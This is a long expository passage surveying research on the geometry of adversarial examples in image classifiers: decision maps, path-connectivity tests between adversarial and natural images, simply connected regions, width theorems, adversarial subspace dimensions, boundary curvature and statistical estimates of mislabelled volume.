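Wang and Telea (2024) repeated this in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* with six classifiers and 100 flowers from the Iris data, using three measurements per flower. They also classified a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 points to find the true regions. The coloured surfaces cut through the true boundaries roughly at right angles, so the lines between colours on a map are where the true boundaries meet the surface.

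One classifier, a decision tree, had a class whose region was split into two disconnected pieces. Only the 2019 method showed them as two separate areas. The maps from DeepView and the supervised method hid the split, so a map can hide real islands as well as show false ones.

With more than three coordinates, nobody can look at the surface, so Wang and Telea estimated its dimension. They took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to account for 95% of their spread. A flat sheet gives 2, however many coordinates the space has. They applied this to 5,000 data points from each of five sets, and again after projecting the points onto a plane and back:

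| Data (number of coordinates) | Original data | 2019 method | Supervised method | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters (10) | 9.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Synthetic clusters (30) | 26.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Synthetic clusters (100) | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Phone sensors (561) | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST (784) | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

DeepView makes a crumpled surface that connects the data points tightly. Its values exceed 2 because a crumpled sheet looks thick when the neighbourhood is larger than the folds, not because it fills more of the space. Wang and Telea checked this with a grid of 500 by 500 pixels. DeepView averaged 2.20 over the pixels, with values of up to 9 near data points, while the other two methods gave exactly 2 almost everywhere. When Wang and Telea generated many more inputs in two of DeepView's high-valued areas, the estimates there also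 dropped close to 2.

The formulas in these programs take two plot coordinates and are smooth or piecewise smooth, so they can't produce anything with more than two dimensions. Continuity alone wouldn't guarantee this, because some continuous curves fill an entire square, as mathematicians have known since 1890. The measurements also show that the surfaces are locally close to flat, apart from the folds in DeepView's.

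### One region can make many patches

A curved surface can cut the same region many times. Take again the flat boundary at t = 0, with "ship" where t is positive and "car" where it is negative. Now let the map have coordinates u and v, both running from 0 to 6π, and suppose that its inverse projection gives the inputs

t = c + cos u + cos v,

which form a surface shaped like an egg carton at an average height of c. The map changes completely with c:

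| Average height c | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Only "ship" |
| 0.5 | Nine separate patches of "car" surrounded by "ship" |
| −0.5 | One connected area of "car" around separate patches of "ship" |
| −2.5 | Only "car" |

The nine patches at c = 0.5 all belong to one half-space. They appear where the surface dips below the boundary, and a path that leaves the surface can connect them without crossing the boundary.

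As with slices, a map is safer evidence that two spots are connected than that they are separate. Two spots that join on a map also join in the full space, as long as the inverse projection is continuous and no strip of another class lies between neighbouring pixels.

### Moving the surface

If the patches depend on where the surface lies, one response is to let the user move the surface. In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) train a network to record the information that the projection loses. For each input, the network produces 16 extra numbers, z, and the training discourages z from repeating information already given by the plot position, y. A second network rebuilds the input from y and z. For handwritten digits, y mostly determines which digit appears and z determines its style.

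The user picks a source position s on the plot and a real input as the target. A slider then changes the input generated at each position p to

Dec(p, z_p + α · K(p, s) · Δz),

where Dec is the rebuilding network, Δz is the difference between the target's z and the source's, and α is the slider. K is 1 at the source and fades with distance, so the surface bulges towards the target near s and stays put elsewhere. Without the slider, the dimension estimate was about 2, as for other methods. Moving α through 50 values between 0 and 0.2 swept out a set of inputs with an estimated dimension of about 3.

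Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that classifies six clusters in three dimensions. Pulling the surface towards a target and pushing it away gave different decision maps of the same network. Moving the surface can also help test whether islands are isolated. Two patches that merge as the slider moves were never isolated from each other, but patches that stay apart may still be connected, because three dimensions are very few out of 784.

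Their comparison of inverse projections is even more relevant to adversarial patches. In one plot of MNIST, a single 2 lay between the clusters of 4s and 6s. At a nearby position, two older methods that interpolate between the plotted inputs generated a 2, but NNinv and LCIP generated a 6. An adversarial example among images of its original class is the same kind of outlier. Whether the map shows a patch around it can depend on whether the inverse projection follows single points closely or smooths them out. DeepView is built to follow single points, so it tends to produce patches.

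### Mapping a different space

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) gives the projection each image's Shapley values instead of its pixels. These values estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Two images that the network handles in a similar way then end up close together, even if one shows a bright digit and the other a dark one. The inverse projection still generates ordinary images for the network to label.

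The table shows how often a plotted image fell on a pixel with the colour of its predicted label:

| Data | Accuracy of the network | Map made from pixels | Map made from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

On SVHN, the map made from pixels was a mass of tiny islands, while the Shapley map of the same network had far fewer and larger areas. This is the clearest case of islands that come from the method, because most of the pixel map's colours were wrong even at the positions of real images.

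But a map with fewer islands can be less accurate. On the four CIFAR-10 classes, the Shapley map looked less fragmented but was slightly less accurate, and on MNIST its accuracy was four or five percentage points lower. Watkin and colleagues argue that a simple convolutional network should have compact regions with smooth boundaries. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence against islands, because we are trying to find out whether the regions are compact.

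The generated CIFAR-10 images also didn't resemble the originals, whichever map they came from. Watkin and colleagues say this doesn't matter for Shapley maps, since the aim is to explore the network's behaviour, not to reproduce the data. But it matters a lot for an adversarial example, because if the generated images around it don't look like the photograph, we can learn little from their labels about what surrounds that photograph in the input space.

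### What patches are still good for

The makers of these maps accept that they show only a surface, but defend them as a way to find inputs worth examining. On Fashion-MNIST, Rodrigues and colleagues found that most misclassified images lay on small islands, so those islands are a good place to start looking for errors. DeepView's map similarly helped locate images with a planted backdoor.

Watkin and colleagues found that the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate areas on the Shapley map of SVHN. Some areas contained bright digits on dark backgrounds, and others contained dark digits on bright backgrounds. They then trained a network on data in which the 3s and 7s had been filtered to show only their edges, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. Earlier researchers had gained 0.65% by filtering every class. The larger gain would be misleading if the 3s and 7s in the test set were also filtered, because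 the filtering would reveal which images were 3s or 7s. The finding about brightness doesn't depend on that result, and it could hold even if the areas were connected in the input space.

I would therefore treat a patch as a reason to look at particular inputs, and only then as a hint about geometry.

### A checklist for reading a patch

1. Check what the picture colours. Blank space on a scatter plot has no label, a slice covers one plane, and a decision map covers one curved surface.
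2. For a slice, find out how someone chose the plane. For a decision map, fit it again without the adversarial example and see whether the patch survives.
3. Look for a real input inside the patch. If there is none, measure how far the generated inputs are from the data and whether they keep their labels after a round trip.
4. Measure distances in the input space, not on a decision map.
5. Change the projection or move the surface. If the patch joins the rest of its class in any of the pictures, and no strip of another class lies between neighbouring pixels, it isn't an isolated component.
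6. If it never joins, search for a path through the full input space before calling it isolated.

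## Are adversarial examples connected to the rest of their class?

A patch in a picture can't show whether an adversarial example is an isolated component. The direct test is to search the full input space for a path from the example to an ordinary member of the adversarial class without leaving that class's decision region.

Ideally, we would count the connected components of each decision region. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) define this count but note that computing it in the full input space can be intractable, so they count components on lines and planes instead. Tests in the full space therefore check one pair of inputs at a time for a connection.

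### Searching for a path

The best-known search comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. Given two inputs with the same label, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between the two inputs.
2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, move it by the smallest change that restores the right one.
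3. Connect the two inputs through this point with two straight segments, and check the labels at closely spaced points along both.
4. If all the labels are right, stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each segment.

The tube from the first section shows how the algorithm handles a bend. Suppose we connect (0, 0, 0), in the middle of the tube, to (4, 0, 3), in the main part of class B. The midpoint, (2, 0, 1.5), and the whole upper half of the line are already in B. The lower half runs through class A. Its midpoint, (1, 0, 0.75), is 0.25 below the main part of B, so the algorithm lifts it to z = 1. The midpoint between the start and this new point, (0.5, 0, 0.5), is closer to the tube than to the main part of B, so the algorithm moves it 0.4 sideways to the tube wall. After more rounds, the path runs up the tube and turns the corner at the top. If we cut the tube, the algorithm keeps dividing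 the segment that crosses the gap and never finishes.

Fawzi and colleagues tested CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, on 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three scenarios. In the first, both inputs were natural images with the same predicted label. In the second, one was a natural image and the other was an adversarial image, such as a photograph of something other than a puma, altered until the network labelled it "puma". In the third, a natural image was paired with random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path between the inputs in every pair.

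The paths had about ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path that short can deviate from the straight line by at most 0.7% of the distance between its ends. For two ImageNet photographs, which might be 100 units apart in L2 distance, the whole path would lie within 0.7 units of the line.

These small corrections are similar in size to adversarial perturbations. Whenever the line enters another class, the algorithm runs a targeted attack on a blend of the two images to bring it back. The paths exist because the desired class is very close to the line along its whole length, and because these nearby regions are connected. If the class were present there only as scattered specks, the algorithm could still correct each midpoint, but the segments between the midpoints would leave the class.

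### How much the paths prove

Fawzi and colleagues wrote in their 2017 preprint that a path "always exists". In the later version, they wrote that the evidence "hints" at this and that they had no formal certificate. They checked labels at intervals of one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images, so a thin strip of another class could lie between two checks. For images 100 units apart, the checks are 0.01 units apart. The continuity bound for AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, is far too weak to rule out such a strip. When the top class leads by 1, the bound guarantees the label only within about a millionth of a unit.

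A strip that thin would be strange, though, because DeepFool typically had to move an ImageNet image about 0.4 or 0.5 units to change its label (on a scale where a typical photograph has length 200), at least 40 times the gap. Strips thin enough to be missed would have to separate the classes in exactly the places where the paths cross.

The paths can also leave the range of valid images. A straight line between two valid images stays within the range, because each colour value on it lies between the values at the two ends. But the algorithm's corrections aren't limited this way, and some may push a colour value slightly below 0 or above 255. The paths therefore show that the inputs are connected in the space of all lists of numbers, but not necessarily in the space of valid images.

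Fawzi and colleagues report similar results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, which are newer than CaffeNet. The number of pairs is a more serious limitation than CaffeNet's age. If 0.3% of the adversarial images had been in isolated components, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 1,000 successes in a row. The test could have missed rare islands, as well as any kind of island that the attack used to make the images rarely reaches.

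A region can be connected without being convex. In a convex region, the straight line between any two points stays inside. Fawzi and colleagues took random blends of several ImageNet images with the same label and checked whether the blend kept that label. Blends of two images kept it about 80% of the time on ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, but blends of five or more usually didn't. In one illustration, the straight line between two images with the same label passes through four other classes.

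Training affects how often such lines leave the class. Li and colleagues counted the separate single-label stretches on lines between random CIFAR-10 training images. Networks with fewer stretches had a smaller gap between training and test errors, with a correlation of 0.98 within each of three network designs. Larger learning rates and smaller batches reduced the count. As in slices, stretches that look separate may still be connected off the line.

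### Newer paths from adversarial examples

Along a straight line between two images that a network puts in the same class, its confidence in that class drops much further when one of the images is an adversarial example. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images from different classes. They altered one image in each pair until a ResNet-50 gave it the other's label, then followed the straight line between the two images. The network was confident of the label at both ends, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in between.

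Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the same effect on GoogLeNet and then looked for a way around it. They used the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the desired class. On each straight line, they recorded the highest loss:

| Ends of the line | Number of pairs | Mean highest loss | Median highest loss | Probability of the class at the median |
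|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural images | 5,000 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 17% |
| A natural and an adversarial image | 5,000 | 5.82 | 5.99 | 0.25% |

To get around such a barrier, they moved the point with the highest loss to lower its loss, keeping it close to where it started and in the plane perpendicular to the line, and then drew a new path through it. This resembles Fawzi's method, but the standard is stricter. The loss has to stay below 0.001, which means a probability of at least 99.9% for the desired class, whereas Fawzi's test only requires the top-scoring class to stay the same along the path.

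Adjusting one point was typically enough to find a low-loss path between two natural images. One test with an adversarial image used a path from a photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver that GoogLeNet labelled "golf ball" after an attack. New barriers appeared on both halves of that path, and removing them took further rounds of adjustment. Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path in every example they tried, but the results for the 5,000 pairs in the table are for straight lines, not for this search.

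The barriers can help detect attacks. Vrabel and colleagues trained a detector on the network's scores and the loss along lines from each input to a reference image of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.7% accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 91.4% against DeepFool, but only 69.8% against the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial examples can therefore be connected to the rest of their class but lie in unusual parts of it.

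Balasubramanian and colleagues also found adversarial examples that a straight line does connect to the rest of their class. Their algorithm starts from a natural image, such as a goose, and moves step by step towards an image of another class, such as a dog. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then makes a small correction to keep the confidence high. The result looks like the dog, but the network still labels it "goose".

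On ImageNet, with an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target photographs by a root-mean-square of 0.008 per colour value, about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, so they are adversarial versions of those photographs. The classifier's confidence averaged 96% along the straight lines from them back to the original images. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like, with the goose at the centre and an arm reaching towards each of the other images they tried.

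Confidence is less uniform in the space between the arms. It averaged only 56% in triangles with the goose at one corner and two of these altered images at the others. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average was 83%, although its altered images differed more from the targets.

The same dog photograph may thus have one "goose" version at the end of a straight arm and another, made by a standard attack, behind a barrier. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, tested something close to whether two such versions are connected. They attacked each image twice from different random starting points, giving two successful changes δ₁ and δ₂, and connected them with the curve

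B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) δ_c + t² δ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. They adjusted δ_c, which controls how the curve bends, to keep the network's error high all along it, and kept every change within the attack's size limit. They did this for 25 images on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, under three measures of distance. The network misclassified every sampled point in five of the six settings, and 99.9% of them in the sixth.

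This is good evidence against the idea that each attack finds its own separate hole in the original class's region. But Kim and colleagues' curves only had to stay outside the original class, so a single curve could pass through several wrong classes. The curves therefore don't show that any one wrong class is connected.

### A possible reason for so many connections

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that regions connect because the input space has so many dimensions. Their argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly chosen cells join into a path. Suppose we divide the input space into small cubes and assign each one to a given class with probability p, independently of the others. In d dimensions, each cube shares a face with 2d others. If d = 3,072 and p = 0.001, a cube has about six neighbours of its own class on average. The class fills only a thousandth of the space, but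 most of its cubes join into one huge network. In a plane, where each square has only four neighbours, nearly all of the class's squares would have no neighbour of the same class.

Even in 3,072 dimensions, about 0.2% of the cubes in this example would have no neighbour of their own class, so the argument implies that islands are rare but possible. It is also a conjecture about untrained networks. Real networks give similar outputs to nearby inputs, so the cubes aren't independent, though Vrabel and colleagues expect this to make connections more likely. They found a low-loss path between two artificial inputs in an untrained ResNet-18, with three intermediate points.

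### What the theorems guarantee

For some networks, mathematicians can prove that no search for a path would fail. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected if the network meets three conditions:

- The first hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before.
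- The weight matrix of each hidden layer has full rank, so the layer loses no more dimensions than its width requires.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous, always increases, and can produce any real number. Leaky rectified units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, meet this condition.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the network chooses a class wherever that class's score is higher than all the others. Each comparison picks out one side of a flat boundary, and the points that satisfy all of them form a convex set, which is connected. Undoing the activation function keeps the set connected because the inverse is continuous. Undoing the weighted sums also keeps it connected, because every possible output of the layer comes from either a single input or a flat space of inputs. The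 set therefore remains connected through each layer back to the input.

The argument fails when a layer is wider than the one before it. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, a hidden layer of one unit, and a second hidden layer of two units. It predicts the first class where x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2 or less than −4, which gives two half-planes separated by a strip of the other class. The single unit maps all inputs to a line, and the next layer folds that line into a V in a plane. A straight boundary in that plane puts both ends of the V on the first class's side and the corner on the other side.

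Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to separate two classes in a plane. Networks with two hidden units could produce only connected regions, as the theorem implies, but those with three could produce disconnected ones. They also construct a counterexample showing that the theorem fails for ordinary rectified units, even if the network satisfies the other conditions.

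*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves a weaker result that does cover rectified units. If no hidden layer is wider than the input, every component of every decision region is unbounded, meaning it extends infinitely far in at least one direction. Such a network can't have a closed island like the cut-off piece of tube in the first section, but it could have the two half-planes, since both are unbounded.

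An unbounded piece of a decision region can still look like an island among valid images, because it only has to reach the edge of their range somewhere. Beise and colleagues give an example of a region that breaks into separate pieces inside a square.

They tested their theorem on points from two spheres with the same centre, using networks with 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs. A network can separate the spheres perfectly only if it encloses the inner one. No network whose layers were only as wide as the input managed this in 100 training runs per setting, but some with one more unit per layer did.

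Neither theorem covers the image networks in the path experiments. The first layer of a ResNet-50 turns 150,528 inputs into 802,816 outputs, more than five times as many. The first layer of ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has as many outputs as inputs, but some later layers are about four times as wide, and its attention steps don't have the form the theorems require. Small fully connected networks for MNIST, with 784 inputs and a few hundred units per layer, can meet the conditions.

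In such small networks, adversarial examples may even connect separate parts of a class. Nguyen and colleagues rotated one image of the digit 1. Rotations between −5 and 5 degrees formed the red class, and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the blue class. The blue images fell into two groups with the red ones in between, but the network met the theorem's conditions, so its blue region had to be connected. Nguyen and colleagues altered a red image slightly until the network labelled it blue, then drew straight lines from it to a blue image in each group. They divided each line into 10,000 steps, and the network labelled every step blue with high confidence. The adversarial example therefore lay on a path through the blue region that joined the two groups.

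They found a similar path on ordinary MNIST, between two images of a 5 through an adversarial image of a 4. They conclude that networks should be wide enough to keep separate groups apart, since forcing them to connect creates adversarial examples. On that view, some islands in a decision region would be desirable.

### Filling loops

Two paths between the same inputs form a loop. If we can shrink every such loop to a point without leaving the region, the region is simply connected. A ring is path-connected but not simply connected, because a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point within the ring.

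Arjhun Swaminathan and Mete Akgün tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They took four images with the same predicted label and used Fawzi's algorithm to connect them in a loop. They then tried to fill the loop, as a soap film fills a wire frame, with a surface on which the label never changes. If such a surface exists, the loop can shrink across it to a point.

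The surface starts as a four-sided patch that blends the four corner images. If the patch contains a wrong label, the program splits it into four smaller patches and moves any new corner with a wrong label back into the class, using a method like DeepFool. It accepts a patch when all the points on a test grid have the right label, or when the corners have the right label and differ by no more than half a grey level per colour value (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 255). If some patches still fail after 14 rounds of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

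| Networks | Loops tested | Loops filled |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained ImageNet networks | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Two trained CIFAR-100 networks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two adjusted untrained CIFAR-100 networks | 1,520 | 877 |

The ImageNet networks included convolutional networks and transformers, and each network was tested on 1,000 loops, one per label. No loop needed more than ten rounds. The first patch was enough for 6.5% of the loops in DenseNet-121 and 41.5% in Swin-T. Swaminathan and Akgün replaced an unsuitable image or reran a missing result in 61 cases, none of which was a failure to fill a loop.

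The untrained networks assign nearly every image to one class, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average score to make several classes appear. Only 7% of the first patch then had the right label, compared with 82% in the trained networks. The adjustment also changes the decision regions, so this difference isn't due to training alone. The 643 unresolved loops may go around real holes, or the program may have stopped too early.

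To check that the program would not fill a loop around a real hole, Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on a region with a known hole, a ring in two coordinates with the other 3,070 left free. The program left the loop around the hole unfilled when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, it missed the hole and filled the loop.

That resolution is coarse compared with adversarial perturbations. Changing every colour value in an ImageNet image by half a grey level moves it an L2 distance of about 0.76, which is more than DeepFool typically needed to change a label. A patch that the program accepted may therefore contain points with other labels. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small. At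 three other size limits, one coarser and two finer, the program filled 575 of 588 loops and failed to correct a corner in the other 13.

### Why filled loops do not rule out islands

Even a perfect version of this test could miss an adversarial island. Suppose class B is a ball of radius 1 in three-dimensional space and class A is everything outside it. A loop of radius 2 around the ball's equator lies in A. The flat disc inside the loop cuts through the ball, but a dome over the ball fills the loop without touching B. Every other loop in A can also be filled without touching B, so A is simply connected even though it surrounds an island. In a plane, a loop around B could not be filled without covering B, because there is no third dimension to go over it.

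The hole in the control was a different kind of obstacle, whose counterpart in three dimensions is an infinitely long pillar. A loop around the pillar can't shrink to a point without crossing it. Loops detect obstacles that extend infinitely in all but two dimensions or form a ring, like a doughnut, but they don't detect balls, however many there are. To detect a ball in d dimensions, we would have to surround it with a closed surface of d − 1 dimensions and show that the surface can't shrink to a point within A. For CIFAR-10, the surface would have 3,071 dimensions, and a grid with only two points along each dimension would need 2^3071 points.

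Paths within A can also go around the ball. The regions tested in trained networks could therefore contain any number of small islands of other classes, and the 8,000 loops could still have been filled. The corners of those loops were also images with the network's normal labels, not adversarial examples.

To check whether part of B is an island, we start inside it and search for a path to the rest of B that never leaves B. Fawzi and colleagues ran this search from 1,000 adversarial images and found a path every time. Those images came from a standard attack, so the result is weaker evidence about islands that might surround images whose wrong labels the classifier memorised. We could also search for a path from DeepView's adversarial ship to a photograph of a real car. A failed search would not prove that the ship is on an island, because the algorithm may miss a path that exists.

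## How many dimensions adversarial regions span and how much space they fill

A path shows that two inputs belong to the same piece of a decision region, but not how large that piece is. Researchers measure size either by counting the independent directions in which a short step from an image leads to an error, or by estimating the share of the volume around the image that the classifier mislabels. People call an adversarial region "small" in either sense, but the two measures can give very different results.

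### Many directions and almost no volume

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit on how many mutually perpendicular steps of length ε from an image can reach a flat boundary at distance δ. The maximum is ε²/δ², rounded down, or the number of dimensions if that is smaller. To reach this maximum, the steps must all make the same angle with the direct route to the boundary. If ε is seven times δ, the maximum is 49 steps, each at about 82 degrees to the direct route and covering a seventh of its length towards the boundary.

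For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a flat boundary gives these figures:

| Length of the step | Perpendicular directions that reach the boundary | Share of random steps that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2δ | 4 | about 10^−194 |
| 7δ | 49 | about 10^−15 |
| 20δ | 400 | 0.3% |
| 55δ | 3,025 | 16% |

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so the last column also approximates the share of the ball around the image that belongs to the adversarial class. At 7δ, that class can be reached in 49 perpendicular directions and takes up almost none of the ball, yet it fills half of the input space. The number of directions also depends heavily on the step length, so it means little on its own.

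Adversarial regions that span the same number of directions can fill very different volumes. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, an introduction for hackers, imagines 20 adversarial directions among the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. It treats them as 2^20 bad combinations out of 2^784, so a random change has about a 10^−230 chance of causing an error. With a flat boundary that also allows 20 directions, the chance is about 10^−10.

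### Counting directions in real networks

Tramèr and colleagues turned their construction into an attack. They computed the gradient, which is the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. They then built steps perpendicular to one another and equally aligned with the gradient, and checked which ones changed the label. On a small fully connected MNIST network, with steps of L2 length 5, an average of 44.28 directions per image changed the label, and over 200 did for the most vulnerable images. Of these directions, an average of 24.87 also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

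They also tried random combinations of the successful directions, again with length 5. These fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%, which is evidence against each direction leading to its own separate pocket. The adversarial inputs probably form a cone around the gradient, not a whole subspace. If the boundary is flat and the original steps only just reach it, every combination with positive weights crosses it, but only about 16% of combinations with random signs do.

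Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in how Tramèr and colleagues counted adversarial dimensions. The method clips any pixel value that leaves the valid range, which changes the direction of a step. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no two steps were still exactly perpendicular. Paiton and colleagues therefore call the subspaces ill-defined. This is a fair objection to the exact numbers, although steps that aren't perpendicular can still be linearly independent.

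*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 perpendicular adversarial directions around each of 500 ImageNet images. For a standard network, Inception v3, it found more than 50 for 30% of the images. For an adversarially trained version, when the attack could make larger changes, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, while most of the others had at least 90. The images with none may still have been vulnerable, because this kind of training can make the gradient misleading without moving the decision boundary much.

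Another approach is to choose a subspace in advance and confine the attack to it. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) did this for 10,000 ImageNet images and found that the attack's success depends on the ratio of the subspace's dimension to the input's. This agrees with the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues, which depends only on that ratio.

### The nearest boundary in fifty directions

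Paiton and colleagues avoided the clipping problem by enforcing the pixel range and the right angles during the search. Their program looks for the shortest change that gives an image any wrong label, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. As with any attack, the distances found are upper limits on the true shortest distances. The team used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. They stopped the search at 50 directions, and it found all 50 for every image.

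Their accuracy figures for the smaller design show how many of the 100 images had a wrong label within a given L2 distance, along the first direction and along the tenth:

| L2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
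| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The distance grew most over the first few directions and more slowly after that. People could see the changes from about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

Flat boundaries would not produce these results. With a single flat boundary, this search would find the direct route and then nothing, because every direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would give at most nine directions. Most of the 50 must therefore come from curved boundaries, although some could come from an imprecise search that leaves part of a direct route for later directions to use.

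Paiton and colleagues also examined the space between the 50 directions. They drew 100 random directions within the subspace that the 50 span, measured the distance to the boundary along each, and repeated this for smaller subspaces. The distances increased smoothly with the number of dimensions and usually varied little, though in a few cases the boundary was much further away between the 50 directions than along them.

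However, these figures leave out every direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. They include as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and as few as 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably furthest away in the omitted directions, so the region may be less uniform than it appears.

MNIST images were harder to attack. For more than 95% of them, the search found fewer than 30 adversarial directions. Most of the adversarial examples lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the edge of the pixel range, which left the adversarial class little room among valid images.

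### How the boundary bends

The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the boundary. The size of each is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend in that direction. A curvature is positive if the boundary bends towards the image, partly wrapping around it, and negative if it bends away, like the near side of a ball. A ball-shaped pocket with a radius of 0.1 would have a curvature of −10 in all 3,071 directions.

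Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary around 50 images, in ten directions each. They found both positive and negative values at every point, so none of these points lies on the surface of a ball or a straight tube. For ordinary networks the average tended to be negative, so the adversarial region bulges towards the image more than it wraps around it. The boundary also curved more strongly near adversarial examples than between two test images, and more strongly in the adversarial directions than in random ones.

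They checked their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known exactly, and report that two earlier formulas fail this test. One of the two, from Ben Poole and colleagues, had an average error of 0.5 for spheres of radius 1 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten. A single extra zero among otherwise correct curvatures would produce exactly these errors, so the formula is better than the test result suggests.

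Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, especially close to them. In the smaller network, it also spread the wrong labels around an image more evenly across the classes for images from eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. In the larger network, it did so for only six. Paiton and colleagues think that after adversarial training, the classes close to an image have less to do with what the image resembles.

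### A pocket with fifty long directions

Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results refute the idea, which they attribute to Szegedy and colleagues, that adversarial examples are isolated. The results count against small, separate pockets scattered around an image, because most random directions between the axes would miss them. But the experiment measured only the distance to the boundary, so it doesn't show how far the adversarial class extends beyond it. If that class filled only a shell 0.01 thick around the image, the boundary would be equally close in every direction, even though the original class would begin again just beyond the shell.

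Fifty directions are also a small part of 3,072. A region could be wide in the 50 directions that the search found but extend only 0.01 in the other 3,022, much like the tube in the first section, which was long in only one direction. More than 99% of the length of a random step lies in those other directions, so nearly every random step longer than about 0.01 would leave the region, which would make it a pocket. Paiton and colleagues measured distances only within the 50 directions, so every distance they measured would still make the region look broad and continuous.

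The search also didn't test whether the adversarial inputs connect to ordinary members of their class. "Refuted" is therefore reasonable for the claim that adversarial examples are scattered specks, but too strong for the broader claim that they lie in pockets.

### Estimating the mislabelled volume

Nobody can measure the mislabelled volume exactly for a large network. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) studies a version of this task, counting the inputs on which a network breaks a given rule. That problem is #P-complete, among the hardest counting problems, and exact counting is impractical even for moderately large networks.

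Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated the volume instead. They considered all images that differ from a test image by at most ε in each pixel, and asked what share of them the network mislabels. Ordinary random sampling fails when the share is tiny, so they split the problem into stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random images from this box, and record how far the best wrong class is behind the right one for each.
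2. Keep the tenth of the images that are closest to an error, and use the least close of them as a threshold.
3. Copy these images until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that falls short of the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches an actual error. Each full stage multiplies the estimated share by one tenth.

With 1,000 moves per copy, estimating a share of 10^−20 takes about 200 million runs of the network, while direct sampling would need more than 10^20. Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts car collisions, for which other programs can prove whether an error exists. The method found an error in all 172 cases that had one, while direct sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight.

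On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the mislabelled share shrank smoothly as the box became smaller. For a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, the estimated share was zero for most of the 50 test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The program stops at exp(−250), or about 10^−109, so "zero" means any share below that.

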